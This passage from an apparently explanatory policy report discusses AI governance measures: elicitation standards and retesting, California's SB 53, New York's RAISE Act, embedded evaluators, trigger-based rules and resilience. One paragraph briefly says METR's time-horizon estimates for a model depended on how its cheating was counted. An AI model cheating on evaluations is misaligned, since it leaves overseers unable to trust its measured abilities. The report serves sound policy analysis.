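| Support for adoption | Adoption | Wider benefits from existing models | High once people depend on AI |
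| Legal powers held in reserve | Release, mainly | Little | High |
| General resilience | None directly, but it limits the damage when any gap closes | Protection from ordinary attacks and accidents | Low |

#### Searching harder and testing again

An elicitation standard would tell developers how hard to search for a model's abilities before release. Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can still find the upper limit of a model's abilities, because trying every scaffold with a large inference budget costs too much. They would base the effort required on who might misuse the model and what resources those people have. Developers could also work with national security agencies that hold restricted data.

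Even a good test goes out of date when somebody invents a new method. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to follow public benchmarks, research papers and code-sharing sites, and to retest released models when a new method appears. For example, if a new scaffold doubled success on a cyber benchmark, the developer would run it on every model it still offers. It could then restrict models it serves through an API, but it could only warn people about open-weight ones.

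Repeated tests would matter even more if models continued to learn after release, because their weights would change. A model could pass its safety tests in January and behave differently by June. Testing a model on its own also can't show what happens when millions of copies interact. For example, the same flaw could make many trading programs sell at once.

Goemans and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the model in four other places.

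- In system governance, a company that builds a much more capable product on someone else's model takes responsibility for testing that product. Regulators would have to find the few such companies among thousands that add little.
- In entity governance, regulators examine how a developer makes decisions and whether its safety staff have real authority. This can turn into paperwork, and it doesn't help with open-weight models that anyone can modify.
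- In agent governance, developers limit what agents may access and give each one an identifier, so that investigators can trace an action to its source.
- In cloud governance, the companies that rent out computers look for signs of misuse, such as a sudden rise in inference compute together with suspicious content.

Cloud governance suits abilities that appear only with a lot of inference compute, since the attacker has to run the model somewhere. But heavy compute use is weak evidence of a crime, because many honest customers also use a lot. Reading customers' data would raise serious privacy problems, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or affordable.

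They reply to critics who think all this is premature and would spread effort too thinly. They accept that some of their proposals may prove unworkable, but think it would be riskier to wait until tests of models have clearly failed before looking for alternatives.

#### What companies have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers some internal use of models as well as public releases. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

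The risk summaries give the state some view of the release gap but don't measure it, because they may not show much about how far an internal model surpasses the public one. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report internal models' benchmark scores, which would be more informative. The state also has to keep the summaries confidential. Amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

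The law defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition leaves out inference compute and scaffolds, so a smaller model could gain a dangerous ability from a new scaffold without coming under the law.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though such a theft could suddenly close the release gap.

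An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Under the enacted law, developers need only explain how they use outside assessors. The law does provide for some correction, since from January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of incidents and review new evidence relevant to the law, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

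New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the New York law would take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, calls for more detail. Winter and Bullock explain that a developer must write both a safety framework and a report on each model, and sometimes has to send them to the European AI Office. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

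Independent researchers can check a public report, while a confidential report to a regulator can include trade secrets that a company would never publish. Winter and Bullock recommend both, with the confidential reports going to national governments because most American states can't handle such material securely. They estimate that the abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

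#### Outsiders inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, using its internal models and talking to its staff. This is the most direct way for an outsider to measure the release gap, and it may also reveal abilities that the company has missed. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, ANI reported. METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data shows that an evaluator can reach a different conclusion from the company, in this case about whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold.

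It also shows how the arrangement can fail. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, so readers couldn't check METR's conclusion. A company can also end an inspection it volunteered for, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Amodei's proposal would make testing compulsory and let the government authorise and inspect the testers. But if the government can block only a release, a company whose model fails the test could still use the model for its own research.

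#### Early access and public expertise

When developers give defenders a model early, they deliberately keep the release gap open so that the defenders can repair flaws. This requires quick repairs, a fair choice of defenders, and good security. As Winter and Bullock point out, a developer can delay a dangerous model's release only if a foreign government hasn't already stolen the weights.

A government with its own experts can check a company's claims about what a model can do, and can run tests that companies can't, such as combining a model with classified information about software flaws. Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important part of preparing. Britain's AISI has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but private companies can pay many times what governments offer. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of outside experts for the government to call on in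 an emergency.

Public computing would let more researchers search for hidden abilities. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster, but only if the state provides the money, and the group's report is due by 1 January 2027. Public computing is more useful together with a right of access to companies' models, because even a well-funded laboratory can't test a model that a company refuses to share.

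#### Helping people use existing models

Training, better products and new rules can all narrow the adoption gap. The usual argument for them is economic, but they also prepare people for future models, because those who already use AI will find the next one less of a shock.

Amodei uses medicine as an example. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests. Companies could then start using simulations as soon as they are good enough, and regulators will have lost little if they never are, as long as they don't lower their standards to suit the new tools.

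Support for adoption fails when the tools are worse than their test scores suggest, as with a sepsis alarm that hospitals used and that missed most cases. It can also benefit sellers more than users, so governments should measure whether patients recover or work gets done faster, rather than how many people subscribe.

#### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass an "if-then" rule that takes effect only when a specified event happens. For example, a developer might have to give the government access to a model before release if the model can break into a defended network without help. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules because rigid rules written too early may address the wrong problem or soon become obsolete. They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models the rules cover, since an agency can update a definition faster.

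A fixed number in a law can go out of date within months. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, based on a model whose reported training cost was far below that limit. The EU's AI Act lets officials update some of its definitions, but it still regulates models, and people often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one.

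A trigger based on a model's abilities is only as reliable as the measurement of those abilities. Suppose a rule had applied to any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was counted, and they fall on both sides of that limit. The company and the government could each have chosen the estimate that suited them. A trigger based on several kinds of evidence would be harder to dispute but slower to apply.

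Agencies that can rewrite definitions have more power and are less accountable to voters. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback and would limit it through oversight by elected politicians. They are more worried about ruling out options altogether. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, before the Senate removed it 99 to 1. If the ban had passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could not have been enforced.

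#### Preparing for damage from any source

Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever causes it. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a hospital can keep backups and practise working without computers. These measures help even when nobody knows which model an attacker used or what else it can do.

That independence is their main advantage over every form of testing. But they are slow to put in place, and the organisations that most need them often have the least money. They also offer little protection against some political dangers. Backups, for example, can't stop a president from using AI to replace officials who would refuse an illegal order.

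### When one measure undermines another

Faster adoption can make misuse easier. Clark noticed that harmful uses of text and image models spread when simple interfaces appeared, because few people had the skills to use the models before that. A simple product that helps nurses write reports can also help fraudsters write convincing letters. Adoption also lets a faulty or hijacked agent do more damage, since people will have connected it to their email, files and bank accounts. A government can reduce these risks while still encouraging adoption by promoting tools for particular jobs, which need fewer permissions than a general agent.

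Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it, so an elicitation method that helps testers find a dangerous ability can also help attackers use it. Testers could share such methods privately, but then defenders outside the group would learn about the danger later, and independent researchers couldn't check the results.

Early access for chosen defenders conflicts with Leicht's aim of giving countries fair access. He fears a country that feels left behind may attack before its rival grows stronger, and he mentions competitive open-source models as one remedy. But open weights would end the defenders' head start on the day of release. A developer could instead offer foreign hospitals and power companies early access through an API, which would protect more people without releasing the weights. Their governments would still depend on the developer and its home government to keep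 the service running.
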